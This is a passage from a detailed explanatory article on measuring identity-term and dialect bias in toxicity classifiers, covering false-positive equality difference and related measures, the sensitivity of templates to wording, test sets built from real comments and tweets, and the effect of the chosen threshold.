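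The published figures are probably sums over the ten training runs. Zhang and colleagues used the released code from this experiment, and their table of ten-run averages lists the baseline at 7.413 and the balanced model at 5.294, each exactly a tenth of the original figure. Google's *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018), a notebook by the same team, also combines several training runs into one figure per type of model, though for a different measure. Dixon and colleagues do not say how they combined the runs, so this is an inference.

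Dividing by ten gives an FPED of about 7.4 for one baseline model, and dividing that by 50 gives 0.15 per term, so a typical term's FPR was 15 percentage points from the overall rate. In the balanced model the difference was about 11 points, so the extra texts removed a little under a third of the variation. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the rates still differed between terms.

The balanced model is unlikely to have reduced the gaps in FPR merely by flagging less of everything, even though the added texts were all harmless. The control received the same number of texts from the same source, and its FPED rose slightly. A model that merely flagged less would also miss more harmful sentences, probably by different amounts for different terms, which would raise its FNED, but the balanced model's FNED fell by 16%. AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed for either model. The experiment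 is therefore good evidence that harmless examples of the right words reduce the bias, at least in a small network trained on these comments.

AUC on ordinary comments could not have revealed the problem. The baseline had the highest AUC of the three models, so anyone choosing a model by that measure alone would have picked it.

### What each summary leaves out

FPED is one of many ways to reduce a list of rates to a single number. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found 26 measures of how a model's performance differs between groups. They showed that 22 of these are variations on three designs: comparing groups in pairs, comparing each group with a background, or comparing all the groups at once. The variations differ in what they compare (such as FPR, accuracy or raw scores) and how they combine the results.

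The choice matters because very different classifiers can have the same FPED. The first row below repeats the invented example, and the other rows change its false-positive rates. Gaps are in percentage points.

| | gay | Muslim | deaf | Canadian | FPED | Largest gap from overall | Highest minus lowest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0.36 | 15 | 28 | 15 |
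| Order reversed | 2% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 0.36 | 15 | 28 | 15 |
| One term stands out | 33% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.36 | 18 | 24 | 3.7 |
| Two high, two low | 24% | 24% | 6% | 6% | 0.36 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| A tenth as many flags | 3% | 1.8% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.036 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 15 |

None of the four summaries shows whether a classifier over-flags "gay" or "Canadian". A ratio can show which rate is higher if the tester always divides in the same order, but some software removes that information. Oracle's fairness library, for example, inverts any ratio below 1.

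FPED can be the same whether one term has most of the excess false positives or two terms share them. The largest gap from the overall rate distinguishes these cases. It is 18 points when one term stands out and 9 points when two terms are high and two are low. Squaring each gap before adding, as Google's notebook does for its own measure, also distinguishes them because it gives more weight to outliers. The sums of squares would be 0.043 in the first case and 0.032 in the second.

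FPED is a sum over the identity terms, so it tends to grow as terms are added. Suppose the tester adds four more nationalities to the original example, each with an FPR of 2%. The classifier has not changed, but the overall rate falls from 15% to 8.5% and FPED rises from 0.36 to 0.65. The mean gap, which is FPED divided by the number of terms, falls from 9 points to 8. The difference between the highest and lowest rates stays at 28 points.

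Comparing the FPEDs of different tests is therefore a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report an FPED of 0.147 for the sexist-tweet baseline, with two groups, and 7.413 for the Wikipedia baseline, with 50. The second FPED is 50 times the first, but the mean gap per group is only twice as large (0.148 against 0.074). With two groups of equal size, FPED is the difference between their FPRs, so 0.147 means that the FPRs for sentences about men and sentences about women differ by about 15 percentage points.

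A long list can also include one group several times. The 50 terms in Dixon and colleagues' plots include "gay", "homosexual", "lesbian", "queer", "bisexual", "lgbt" and "lgbtq", but only "deaf", "blind" and "paralyzed" for disability. If a classifier over-flags everything to do with sexual orientation, that fault enters the sum seven times. Czarnowska and colleagues allow several terms per group, such as "woman" and "female" for women. A tester can average the FPRs within each group and then compare the groups, as long as the individual rates remain available to anyone checking whether one word behaves differently from its synonyms.

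FPED depends on the overall level of flagging, but the ratio does not. In the last row of the table, the classifier makes a tenth as many false positives, in the same proportions across terms, so FPED falls by nine tenths and the ratio stays at 15. FPED reflects how many harmless texts are affected, and the ratio shows how unevenly the classifier spreads its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second kind of model on Civil Comments, giving extra weight to comments whose label was unusual for the identities they mentioned, such as harmless comments about gay people. FPED on the templates fell from 3.088 to 0.085, but the overall FPR also fell, from 3.5% to 0.1%. When all terms have equally many harmless sentences, FPED cannot exceed twice the number of terms times the overall FPR. That limit is 3.5 for the original model (2 × 50 × 0.035) and about 0.1 for the reweighted one, though the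 rounding of 0.1% makes the second figure imprecise. Both models came close to their limit, so the few remaining false positives may have been about as concentrated on particular terms as before. The change was still a large improvement for people who post harmless comments, but the drop in FPED does not prove that the model had started to treat the terms alike.

Ratios of false-positive rates can be misleading or undefined when the rates are low. If a classifier flags three of 1,000 harmless sentences for one term and one of 1,000 for another, the ratio is 3, although the counts differ by only two sentences. If it flags none for the second term, the ratio is undefined.

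The size of the gap depends on what a term's FPR is compared with. In the original example, the FPR for "gay" is 15 points above the overall rate, 20 points above the average of the other three terms and 28 points above the rate for "Canadian". The overall rate includes the term under study, which makes the gap smaller. The effect is slight with 50 terms, but it halves the gap when there are two groups of equal size. Comparing the term or group with all the others combined avoids this.

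Czarnowska and colleagues suggest using a privileged group as the background when testing whether a classifier treats disadvantaged groups differently from it. The result is then easy to explain, for example "the classifier flags harmless sentences about gay people 15 times as often as those about Canadians". But every gap then depends on one group's FPR, so if that rate happens to be two points too low, every other group looks two points worse. The tester should also choose the background group before seeing the results, because picking the group with the lowest FPR afterwards guarantees the largest possible gaps.

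Software defaults determine some of these choices. A measure in PyTorch's documentation subtracts the lowest group value from the highest. Oracle's demographic-parity measure can return either the largest distance between groups or the mean distance, and returns the mean by default. On the original example, the largest distance between two terms' FPRs is 28 points and the mean over all pairs is about 15, so two testers could report different gaps from the same predictions.

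It is most useful to publish the full list of rates, with the number of harmless sentences behind each one and its signed gap from a stated baseline. Czarnowska and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the groups' results separate when it matters how each group contributes. A tester who needs one number to compare two versions of a classifier can use the mean gap, if both are tested on the same terms and sentences. The largest gap should appear next to it, because improvement for many groups can hide a worse result for one. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that summaries of group differences can be statistically biased and suggest a large disparity where there is little.

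### How much depends on the wording

Using the same sentences for every term isolates the effect of the term, but the result may hold only for those sentences. If "I am a [IDENTITY] person" produces a large gap in false-positive rates and "I identify as [IDENTITY]" produces none, the tester has learned how the classifier treats one phrase but little about how it behaves in general.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how serious this objection is. They took five templates from a later version of Dixon and colleagues' set and wrote 43 variations with roughly the same meaning. Some made tiny changes, such as adding an exclamation mark. Others changed the tense, replaced a word with a synonym or rearranged the sentence, so that "You are a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY]" became "A [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY] person is what you are".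 The researchers kept the variations that a majority of a small group of language-processing experts approved. They then ran the original templates and the approved variations through a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which they had trained on Wikipedia comments.

Across all the sentences, rewording the templates lowered FPED from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised FNED from 1.22 to 2.77. The classifier and the identity terms stayed the same. The 25% drop in FPED was close to the 29% drop that Dixon and colleagues achieved by balancing the training data. Anyone who tested an old model with one set of templates and a new model with another could therefore mistake the effect of rewording for a reduction in bias.

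The results for individual templates varied even more. The reworded figures are averages over the variations of each template.

| Original template | Sentences | FPED, original | FPED, reworded | FNED, original | FNED, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [NAME] is a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY] | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
| You are a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY] | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
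| Being [IDENTITY] is [ADJECTIVE] | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| [VERB] [IDENTITY] | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
| I am/hate [IDENTITY] | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
| All | 75,700 | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

The template that includes a name produced 95% of the sentences, because each combination of adjective and identity term appeared with dozens of names. The totals match an average weighted by the number of sentences, so they mostly reflect that template. "You are a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY]" had an FPED of 19.2, close to the maximum of 25 for 50 terms, but it made up only 2% of the sentences and barely affected the total. If all five templates counted equally, rewording would lower the average FPED by 18% instead of 25% and raise the average FNED by 41% instead of 127%. The results would still be unstable, but the 127% increase depends heavily on the name template.

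The smallest template has the opposite problem, because its 100 or so sentences include only one "I am" and one "I hate" sentence for each of about 50 terms. With one harmless sentence per term, a term's FPR can only be 0% or 100%. If the classifier flags just one harmless sentence, that term is 98 points above the overall rate of 2%, and the other 49 terms are 2 points below it. The FPED is then 0.98 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.96, which is exactly the published figure, so a single flagged sentence probably accounts for the whole result.

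Small changes in wording can have such large effects partly because a sentence is flagged only if its score crosses a threshold. Suppose "gay" adds 0.15 to the score of any sentence and the threshold is 0.5. A sentence that would otherwise score 0.40 now crosses the threshold, while one that would score 0.20 does not. The word raises both scores equally, but only the first sentence becomes a false positive. Templates that score close to the threshold therefore produce large gaps, and templates with very low scores produce none.

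Some of the changes may also reflect differences in meaning, because Seshadri and colleagues did not require exact paraphrases. For example, "has the qualities of a" does not mean quite the same thing as "is a". Their table gives the equality differences without the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether the rates for different terms became more alike or the classifier flagged fewer of the reworded sentences. Flagging fewer sentences would tend to lower FPED and raise FNED, which is the pattern they found.

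In the same study, the problem also occurred with a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers reworded seven templates and compared the classifier's scores for men and women. For 13 of the 40 variations, a statistical test for gender bias gave a different result than it had for the original template, and one variation reversed the direction of the bias.

The sizes of these changes come from models built on RoBERTa, but Wang and colleagues' tests of topic cues show that presentation can also affect recent language models.

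A tester therefore needs many phrasings, with the same sentences used for every term. Seshadri and colleagues advise using carefully handwritten test sets, such as HateCheck, where suitable ones exist, and otherwise writing a broader range of templates. A tester should write several phrasings of each idea, such as a neutral self-description, and settle on them before running the classifier, so that nobody can later pick the phrasing with the most convenient result. Each template should have equal weight, however many names or adjectives the tester can insert into it.

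The tester should then compute each term's gap for each template. If "gay" has an above-average FPR in 18 of 20 templates, the classifier very probably has a general problem with the word. If the whole gap comes from two templates, the problem is with those phrases, and the tester should write more sentences like them before drawing a conclusion about the term.

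## Using real tweets and comments

Even a large set of templates contains only the phrasings its writers thought of. Real comments are longer, and people writing them use sarcasm, quote insults to complain about them, and change the subject halfway through. Commenters also mention groups without using any word on a tester's list, as in Borkan and colleagues' examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". Three Jigsaw engineers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, wrote that synthetic comments capture none of the "complexity and variety" of real ones.

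Real text is also harder to use. The author of a template fixes its label in advance, but someone has to decide whether each comment is harmful, and readers disagree. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which draws on data from 16,221 people in the US, notes that the same content may be benign or toxic depending on the reader's social position and experience. Unlike templates, real comments also differ in content from one group to another.

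Testers have built test sets from real text in four ways. They have taken text from a source they assume to be harmless, had people label comments for both toxicity and identity, searched existing datasets for identity terms, and grouped texts by the writer's dialect or community.

### Text from a source assumed to be harmless

The easiest way to get labels is to choose a source that should contain almost no abuse and count every flag as a false positive. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, did this with politicians to test whether a small neural network they had trained was less biased than Perspective. They had trained it on news-site comments, balanced so that half of the comments that mentioned identities were toxic.

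They collected the latest 200 tweets from every member of the US House of Representatives as of 17 May 2018, 84,502 in total. Of these, 1,984 mentioned at least one identity. Perspective flagged 10.3% of the 1,984, and their own model flagged 6.9%. Perspective alone flagged 145 tweets, and their model alone flagged 78. It follows from these figures that both flagged 59 tweets and neither flagged the other 1,702.

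| | Their model flags | Their model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective flags | 59 | 145 | 204 |
| Perspective passes | 78 | 1,702 | 1,780 |
| Total | 137 | 1,847 | 1,984 |

Both classifiers scored the same tweets, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the 223 tweets on which the classifiers disagree, because the other 1,761 say nothing about which of them flags more. If both flagged at the same underlying rate, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 111 would fall on each side. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

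χ² = (145 − 78)² / (145 + 78) = 4,489 / 223 ≈ 20.1

If the flagging rates were equal, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 20.1 less than once in 100,000 tries. The calculation treats the tweets as independent. Many come from the same politician, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these odds suggest, but chance is still a poor explanation for the difference.

Reichert and colleagues' model flagged fewer of these tweets than Perspective did. They conclude that it was better at reducing identity-driven bias, but the model could have flagged fewer tweets for other reasons.

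One is the threshold, which they set at 0.5 for their own model and do not state for Perspective. Raising Perspective's threshold until it flagged 137 tweets would remove the difference without changing the classifier. It would be fairer to compare the models at thresholds where both catch the same share of toxic comments.

The study also left out the other 82,518 tweets, so it had no background to compare the 1,984 with. Suppose Perspective flagged 9% of the other tweets and the new model flagged 1%. The gap would then be 1.3 points for Perspective and 5.9 for the new model, making the new model more biased.

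The new model's published FPR on labelled news comments was 11% for those that mentioned an identity and 6% for the rest. Before the researchers balanced the training data, the same kind of network had FPRs of 3% and 1%. Balancing therefore lowered the ratio between the rates but widened the gap from two percentage points to five.

Even these rates may have the wrong denominator. The paper reports FNRs of 5% and 2% and an AUC of 0.82 for the balanced model, but a classifier with such low error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.84. The figures are more consistent if the researchers divided the errors by all the comments in each group, instead of dividing false negatives by the harmful comments and false positives by the harmless ones. The true FPRs would then be about 13% and 6%.

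The last problem is the assumption that politicians do not tweet toxic content. A study described in American University's *To Tweet or Not to Tweet*, for which students coded 2,500 messages by hand, classed about 3% of nearly 5 million tweets by members of Congress as uncivil. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,984 tweets would be uncivil. Perspective flagged only 67 more tweets than the new model did, so some of those extra flags may have been correct. The comparison is rough, because an uncivil tweet is not necessarily toxic and tweets about identity may differ from the average.

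Another study found that incivility in 1.3 million congressional tweets rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022). But the researchers measured incivility with Perspective, as the British Psychological Society explains, so their figures cannot be used to check the assumption or show whether Perspective's flags are mistaken.

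The size of the error from assuming that a source is harmless depends on h, the share of its texts that are in fact harmful:

share flagged = (1 − h) × FPR + h × (1 − FNR)

If a source has h = 3% and the classifier has an FNR of 20%, a true FPR of 5% means that the classifier flags 7.3% of the texts. With a true FPR of 1%, it flags 3.4%, so a tester who counted every flag as a mistake would report more than three times the true rate. The assumption therefore inflates the estimate most, relative to the true rate, when the classifier makes few false positives.

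A few people could check this in a day by labelling the 282 House tweets that at least one of the two classifiers flagged. The labellers should not know which classifier flagged a tweet, and the set should include some unflagged tweets. Their labels would give the number of false positives directly. The denominator of the false-positive rate would still include any toxic tweets that both classifiers missed, but these would barely change the rate.

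The tweets that Reichert and colleagues quote look harmless, and they suggest that the classifiers failed on different material. Only Perspective flagged a tweet remembering the victims of the Holocaust and another about black girls missing out on education because of biased discipline. Only the new model flagged good wishes for Ramadan and for Israel's independence day, and a tweet marking Transgender Day of Visibility. The researchers think that Perspective misclassified descriptions of injustice as abuse, while their own model was trained on too few comments about religion and sexuality. Because they pooled every identity, their lower total could hide a higher false-positive rate for Muslims, Jews or trans people.

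### Comments labelled for toxicity and identity

Civil Comments avoids most of these problems because people read and labelled the comments. It began as a commenting plugin for independent news sites. According to TensorFlow, when the service shut down in 2017, it released an archive of public comments written between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language sites. Jigsaw then added labels for toxicity and identity. The archive has no user IDs, so a tester can't tell whether one person wrote many of the comments about a group.

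Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* lists 1,804,874 comments for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing. Raters labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The toxicity score is the share of raters who chose one of the first two labels, and researchers usually count a comment as toxic if the score is at least 0.5.

Raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing every applicable answer from a list. The lists covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. These labels capture indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage", but the categories are broad. Disability has only four options: physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric, and other. To measure the FPR for "deaf", a tester would still have to search for the word.

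Borkan and colleagues give counts and base rates for five groups. The last column is calculated from them.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Share toxic | Harmless comments (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% | 46,100 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% | 37,800 |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% | 7,900 |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% | 2,000 |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% | 1,000 |
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | 1,660,000 |

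All five groups have base rates well above the average. Comments that mention heterosexual people are toxic nearly three times as often as comments in general, perhaps because people mention them mostly in arguments about sexuality. With almost 8,000 harmless comments about gay people, a tester can measure that group's FPR far more precisely than with the 370 harmless Wikipedia comments that contained "gay".

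Only about 450,000 of the comments have identity labels, and they are not a random sample. Borkan and colleagues, who built the set, say they used models to preselect some of the comments so that raters would see identity content often, although Reichert and colleagues describe the comments as randomly selected. Preselection provides more comments about the groups of interest, but it means the subset can't be used to estimate how often people mention those groups on news sites. The models may also have missed unusual or indirect mentions, which are part of the reason for using real text.

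Raters can disagree about whether a comment mentions a group, as well as whether it is toxic, so a tester needs a rule for counting mentions. Reichert and colleagues counted a mention if at least one rater saw it. By that rule, 226,234 of the 405,130 identity-labelled comments in their copy mentioned at least one identity, and 14.9% of those were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* required a score of at least 0.5. The looser rule includes more indirect mentions but also more comments that one rater labelled by mistake.

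The same 2026 study drew on a huge dataset but had few test comments about each identity group. It sampled 200,000 comments and set aside a tenth for testing. Of those 20,000 comments, 247 were about Muslims, 146 about black people, 129 about gay men and lesbians, and 83 about Jews. If 28% of the 129 were toxic, as in the full set, about 92 harmless ones remain, and each false positive changes the FPR by about a percentage point. Hindus and atheists had fewer than 50 comments each, so the study did not report results for them. A tester who needs these groups should keep the identity-labelled comments for testing and train on the others.

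The study put another 18,217 of the 20,000 test comments in a background group with "no identity mentioned". But raters had checked only about a quarter of the full dataset for identities, so they had not checked most of these comments, and some must mention the groups under study. Such comments make the background resemble the subgroups, which tends to hide a gap between them. It is safer to build the background only from comments that raters checked and found to mention no identity.

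On Civil Comments, Perspective did worst on roughly the same groups as on templates, but Borkan and colleagues found larger differences between groups in the real comments. Researchers still use the dataset, though its comments are about ten years old and cover the arguments of that time.

Some newer sets have better labels but still don't use real posts. *ModelCitizens* (2025) has 6,822 posts about eight groups, labeled separately by people who belong to the group and people who do not, so a tester can check whether group members consider a post harmless when outsiders call it toxic. But the posts come from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection, and a language model wrote the surrounding conversation for 4,302 of them.

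Machine-written text can still reveal a classifier's faults. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 generated texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". So 85% of its flags for this group were wrong. That figure is not the FPR, but it suggests that the problem with "gay" persisted after the early versions of the classifier.

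### Searching an existing dataset for identity terms

Most collections of hateful and harmless posts have no identity labels. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) used two automatic methods to find the posts about men and women.

The simpler method counts gendered words, such as "he", "mother" and "actress", and assigns the text to whichever gender has more. It leaves out ties and texts with no gendered words. The other method looks for grammatical patterns in a fixed order, starting with the subject of the sentence. For "He thinks women can't drive", the first method finds one word for each gender and leaves the sentence out. The second classifies the text as being about a man because "he" is the subject, although the insult is aimed at women.

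Sobhani and Delany checked both methods against the human labels on about 63,000 Civil Comments texts:

| | Word counts | Grammatical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Comments given a gender | 77% | 84% |
| Correct, of those given a gender | 89% | 82% |
| Correct, of those called female | 97% | 94% |
| Correct, of those called male | 81% | 72% |

The pattern method covers more comments but makes more mistakes, especially for men. More than a quarter of the comments it called male had a different label. If these comments were really about women, they would shrink any measured gap between the two groups. The word list includes "god" as a male term, so it counts "oh my god" as a mention of a man. Neither method recognises names or any gender besides male and female.

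The researchers used the pattern method on three hate-speech datasets. They trained a BERT model on 80% of the texts in each dataset, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over three random splits. They report accuracy on harmless texts about women minus accuracy on harmless texts about men. Accuracy on harmless texts is 1 − FPR, so reversing the sign gives the FPR for texts about women minus the FPR for texts about men. The gaps below are these differences in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on harmful texts and accuracy on harmless texts.

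| Dataset | FPR gap | FNR gap | Balanced accuracy, real texts | Balanced accuracy, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 tweets labelled sexist, racist or neutral | +8.6 | −9.3 | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| 24,000 tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither | +8.3 | −2.0 | 93.0% | 73.0% |
| 35,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites | +10.9 | −3.3 | 80.8% | 78.5% |

All three models flagged harmless texts about women more often and missed fewer of the harmful ones, which suggests that they scored texts about women too high overall. The gaps may be less certain than they look, because the method identified only about 5% of the harmless tweets in the second dataset as being about women. That is roughly 210 tweets, or 42 in each test portion, so a gap of 8.3 points amounts to three or four tweets.

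Sobhani and Delany take the low accuracy on templates as a sign that templates do not reflect the content of these datasets. This is convincing for the first two datasets, but for the third the difference is only 2.3 points. They also did not publish the gender gap on the templates, so the experiment does not show whether templates and real posts would lead to different conclusions about bias.

The way an existing dataset was collected can also affect the FPR measured on it. Collection of the 24,000 tweets started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. The harmless tweets in the dataset are therefore unusually likely to contain words that look hateful, and a classifier will probably have a higher FPR on them than on ordinary tweets.

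Some tests deliberately use posts containing those suspicious words. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) built a competition dataset by searching Twitter and Reddit collections for slurs and other words for LGBTQ people, favouring posts that also contained words such as "pride" and "rainbow". The dataset has 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022 in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers judged whether the writer of each post was reclaiming the term.

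These posts could replace the handwritten reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, but the English part is weak. By majority vote, annotators labeled only 147 of its 1,711 posts as reclaimed uses. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 in Spanish and 0.60 in Italian. The English posts also came without their writers' profiles, which can help annotators judge whether a slur is being reclaimed. The other 1,564 English posts can't all be treated as harmful, because a writer can mention a slur without reclaiming it or attacking anyone.

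### Texts grouped by the author's dialect or community

The last way to build a set is to group texts by who wrote them instead of whom they mention. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared tweets in African-American English with tweets in what they call white-aligned English. Tweets rarely come with their author's race, so the researchers used an earlier model that estimates dialect from a tweet's words. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on who lived there.

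Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the collection of hateful and offensive tweets that Sobhani and Delany later used. It mislabeled 46.3% of the African-American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. A second classifier, trained on 100,000 tweets with different labels, mislabeled 26.0% of the African-American English tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned ones as abusive. The 46.3% is not exactly an FPR for harmless tweets, because the first dataset labels "offensive" and "hate speech" separately and a hateful tweet classified as offensive also counts as a false positive.

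The researchers then ran the first classifier on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. It gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African-American English and 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. In another collection, where 4,132 people had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones. The smaller gap makes sense, because many African Americans do not write in the dialect, or do so only some of the time. Sap and colleagues had to assume only that neither group's tweets were more toxic on average, not that the tweets were harmless. They acknowledge that testing even this assumption would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

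An experiment with raters shows how hard it is to label tweets correctly. Raters judged whether tweets in African-American English could be offensive to anyone. When they had no extra information, 42.5% of their answers were yes. The share fell to 33.1% when they saw the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white. Raters who don't know the dialect may label some harmless tweets as offensive, and a test that uses those labels would count a classifier's false positives on those tweets as correct.

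Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. Those classifiers are now out of date, but *How AI Fails* repeated the comparison in 2025 with toxic-bert, a public model trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. It used 10,000 tweets per dialect from the collection Sap and colleagues had used, each with an estimated probability above 80% of being in that dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African-American English and 0.15 for standard English.

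The study plots the share of tweets flagged in each dialect at each threshold. It treats this share as the false-positive rate by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were benign, which it lists as a limitation. Nobody read the tweets to check, and one of the study's own examples appears to be about someone calling people ugly. The paper also concludes that the model silences one group more for saying the same thing in another dialect, but the two sets of tweets differ in content, so swearing or subject matter may explain some of the gap.

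Tweets can also be grouped by community instead of dialect. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, studied tweets by drag queens, who may use "mock impoliteness", or friendly insults, to cope with hostility. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). White nationalists are not a harmless comparison group, since they can express hateful views in polite language. The finding shows that the scores follow wording more closely than intent, but it does not give an FPR for either group.

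A classifier can pass a test built on dialect and fail one built on identity terms, so testing for both kinds of bias requires two sets of texts. Templates can help with dialect too. *How AI Fails* pairs "She is at the library studying" with "She at the library studying", which leaves out only the verb and means the same thing. If a classifier scores the second sentence higher, the difference comes from the grammar.

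## Choosing a threshold, and measures that do without one

The gap between two groups' false-positive rates depends on the threshold. Suppose a tester scores ten harmless sentences about each of two groups and gets these results:

Group A: 0.11, 0.22, 0.30, 0.42, 0.45, 0.52, 0.55, 0.63, 0.66, 0.72

Group B: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.62, 0.84, 0.91

| Threshold | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap (A minus B), in points |
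|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70% | 30% | +40 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | +20 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.4 the classifier looks heavily biased against group A, at 0.6 it looks fair, and at 0.8 it looks biased against group B. This happens because most of group A's scores are in the middle of the range, while group B's are mostly low with a few very high ones.

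The FPR gap is always zero at extreme thresholds, where the classifier flags everything or nothing. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports a case in which raising the threshold shrank the difference in FPR almost to zero while the difference in FNR approached its maximum of one. Anyone who reports only false positives can therefore make almost any classifier look fair by setting the threshold high enough.

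The same thing happens with single sentences. In *How AI Fails*, toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" at 0.90. A threshold of 0.70 flags only the second sentence, 0.60 flags both and 0.95 flags neither, although the difference between the scores stays the same.

### Which threshold to use

If a site already uses the classifier, measuring at the site's own threshold gives the gap its users experience. But thresholds can differ between sites and change over time. A test at Coral Project's default of 0.8 does not show the gap on a site that has lowered it to 0.6.

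The equal error rate, which Dixon and colleagues used, does not depend on any particular site, but it can leave models flagging different shares of harmless comments. A model whose false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5% flags half as many harmless comments as one whose rates are both 10%, so its gaps between identity terms will tend to be smaller too.

A tester can instead fix the overall FPR, at 5% for example, by setting the threshold so that 5% of a large sample of ordinary harmless comments score above it. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia test set, the classifier would then flag the 1,440 highest-scoring harmless comments. The sample should not consist of templates, because their overall FPR depends on the mix of phrasings. Since 5% is arbitrary, the calculation is worth repeating at 1% and 10%.

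Plotting each group's FPR at every threshold is the most complete option. The plot would show that the order of groups A and B reverses above 0.6. But it would also include wide ranges of thresholds that no site would use, and at high thresholds a group's curve may depend on two or three comments. A tester should mark the range of plausible thresholds on the plot and report the rates at one threshold chosen in advance.

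### Comparing two models

Two models can rank texts equally well and still have very different error rates, because their thresholds sit at different points. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested commercial moderation services on several datasets. These are their results for Amazon Comprehend and Perspective on Civil Comments and on the machine-generated ToxiGen texts:

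| Dataset | Service | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Amazon | 97.4% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Civil Comments | Perspective | 97.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| ToxiGen | Amazon | 79.2% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| ToxiGen | Perspective | 82.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

On Civil Comments, the services had almost the same AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. But Perspective flagged fewer than half as many harmless comments and missed more than twice as many harmful ones. On ToxiGen, Perspective had the higher AUC but still missed three quarters of the harmful texts.

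Perspective's overall FPR of 1.2% limits how large the gap between groups can be. If a test set had eight groups with equally many harmless texts, no group's FPR could exceed 9.6% (8 × 1.2%). At Amazon's overall FPR of 7.2%, one group's rate could reach 57.6%. Perspective could therefore show smaller gaps than Amazon simply because it flags less.

Newer models differ even more. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that Laya, one of its models, caught only 6.1% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, when asked directly for a decision. If half of the posts were hateful, its precision of 72.3% would imply an FPR of about 2%. An FPR gap measured at that setting would be of little use for predicting how Laya would behave if a site adjusted it to catch most hate speech.

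To compare two models fairly, a tester should set a separate threshold for each, so that both have the same overall FPR or the same recall (the share of harmful texts caught, or 1 − FNR). Matching the overall FPR shows how each model distributes a given number of false positives among the groups. Matching recall suits a site that has decided how much abuse it must catch. At matched recall, a more accurate model will flag fewer harmless comments overall, and its gaps may shrink for that reason alone. This benefits the people who write those comments, but it does not show that the model relies less on identity terms. In either case, the tester should also report the rate that was not matched.

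### AUC and the shift it misses

Borkan and colleagues object to measuring bias at a single threshold because a classifier's users may apply many thresholds, or none if they only sort comments by score. They propose measures based on AUC instead.

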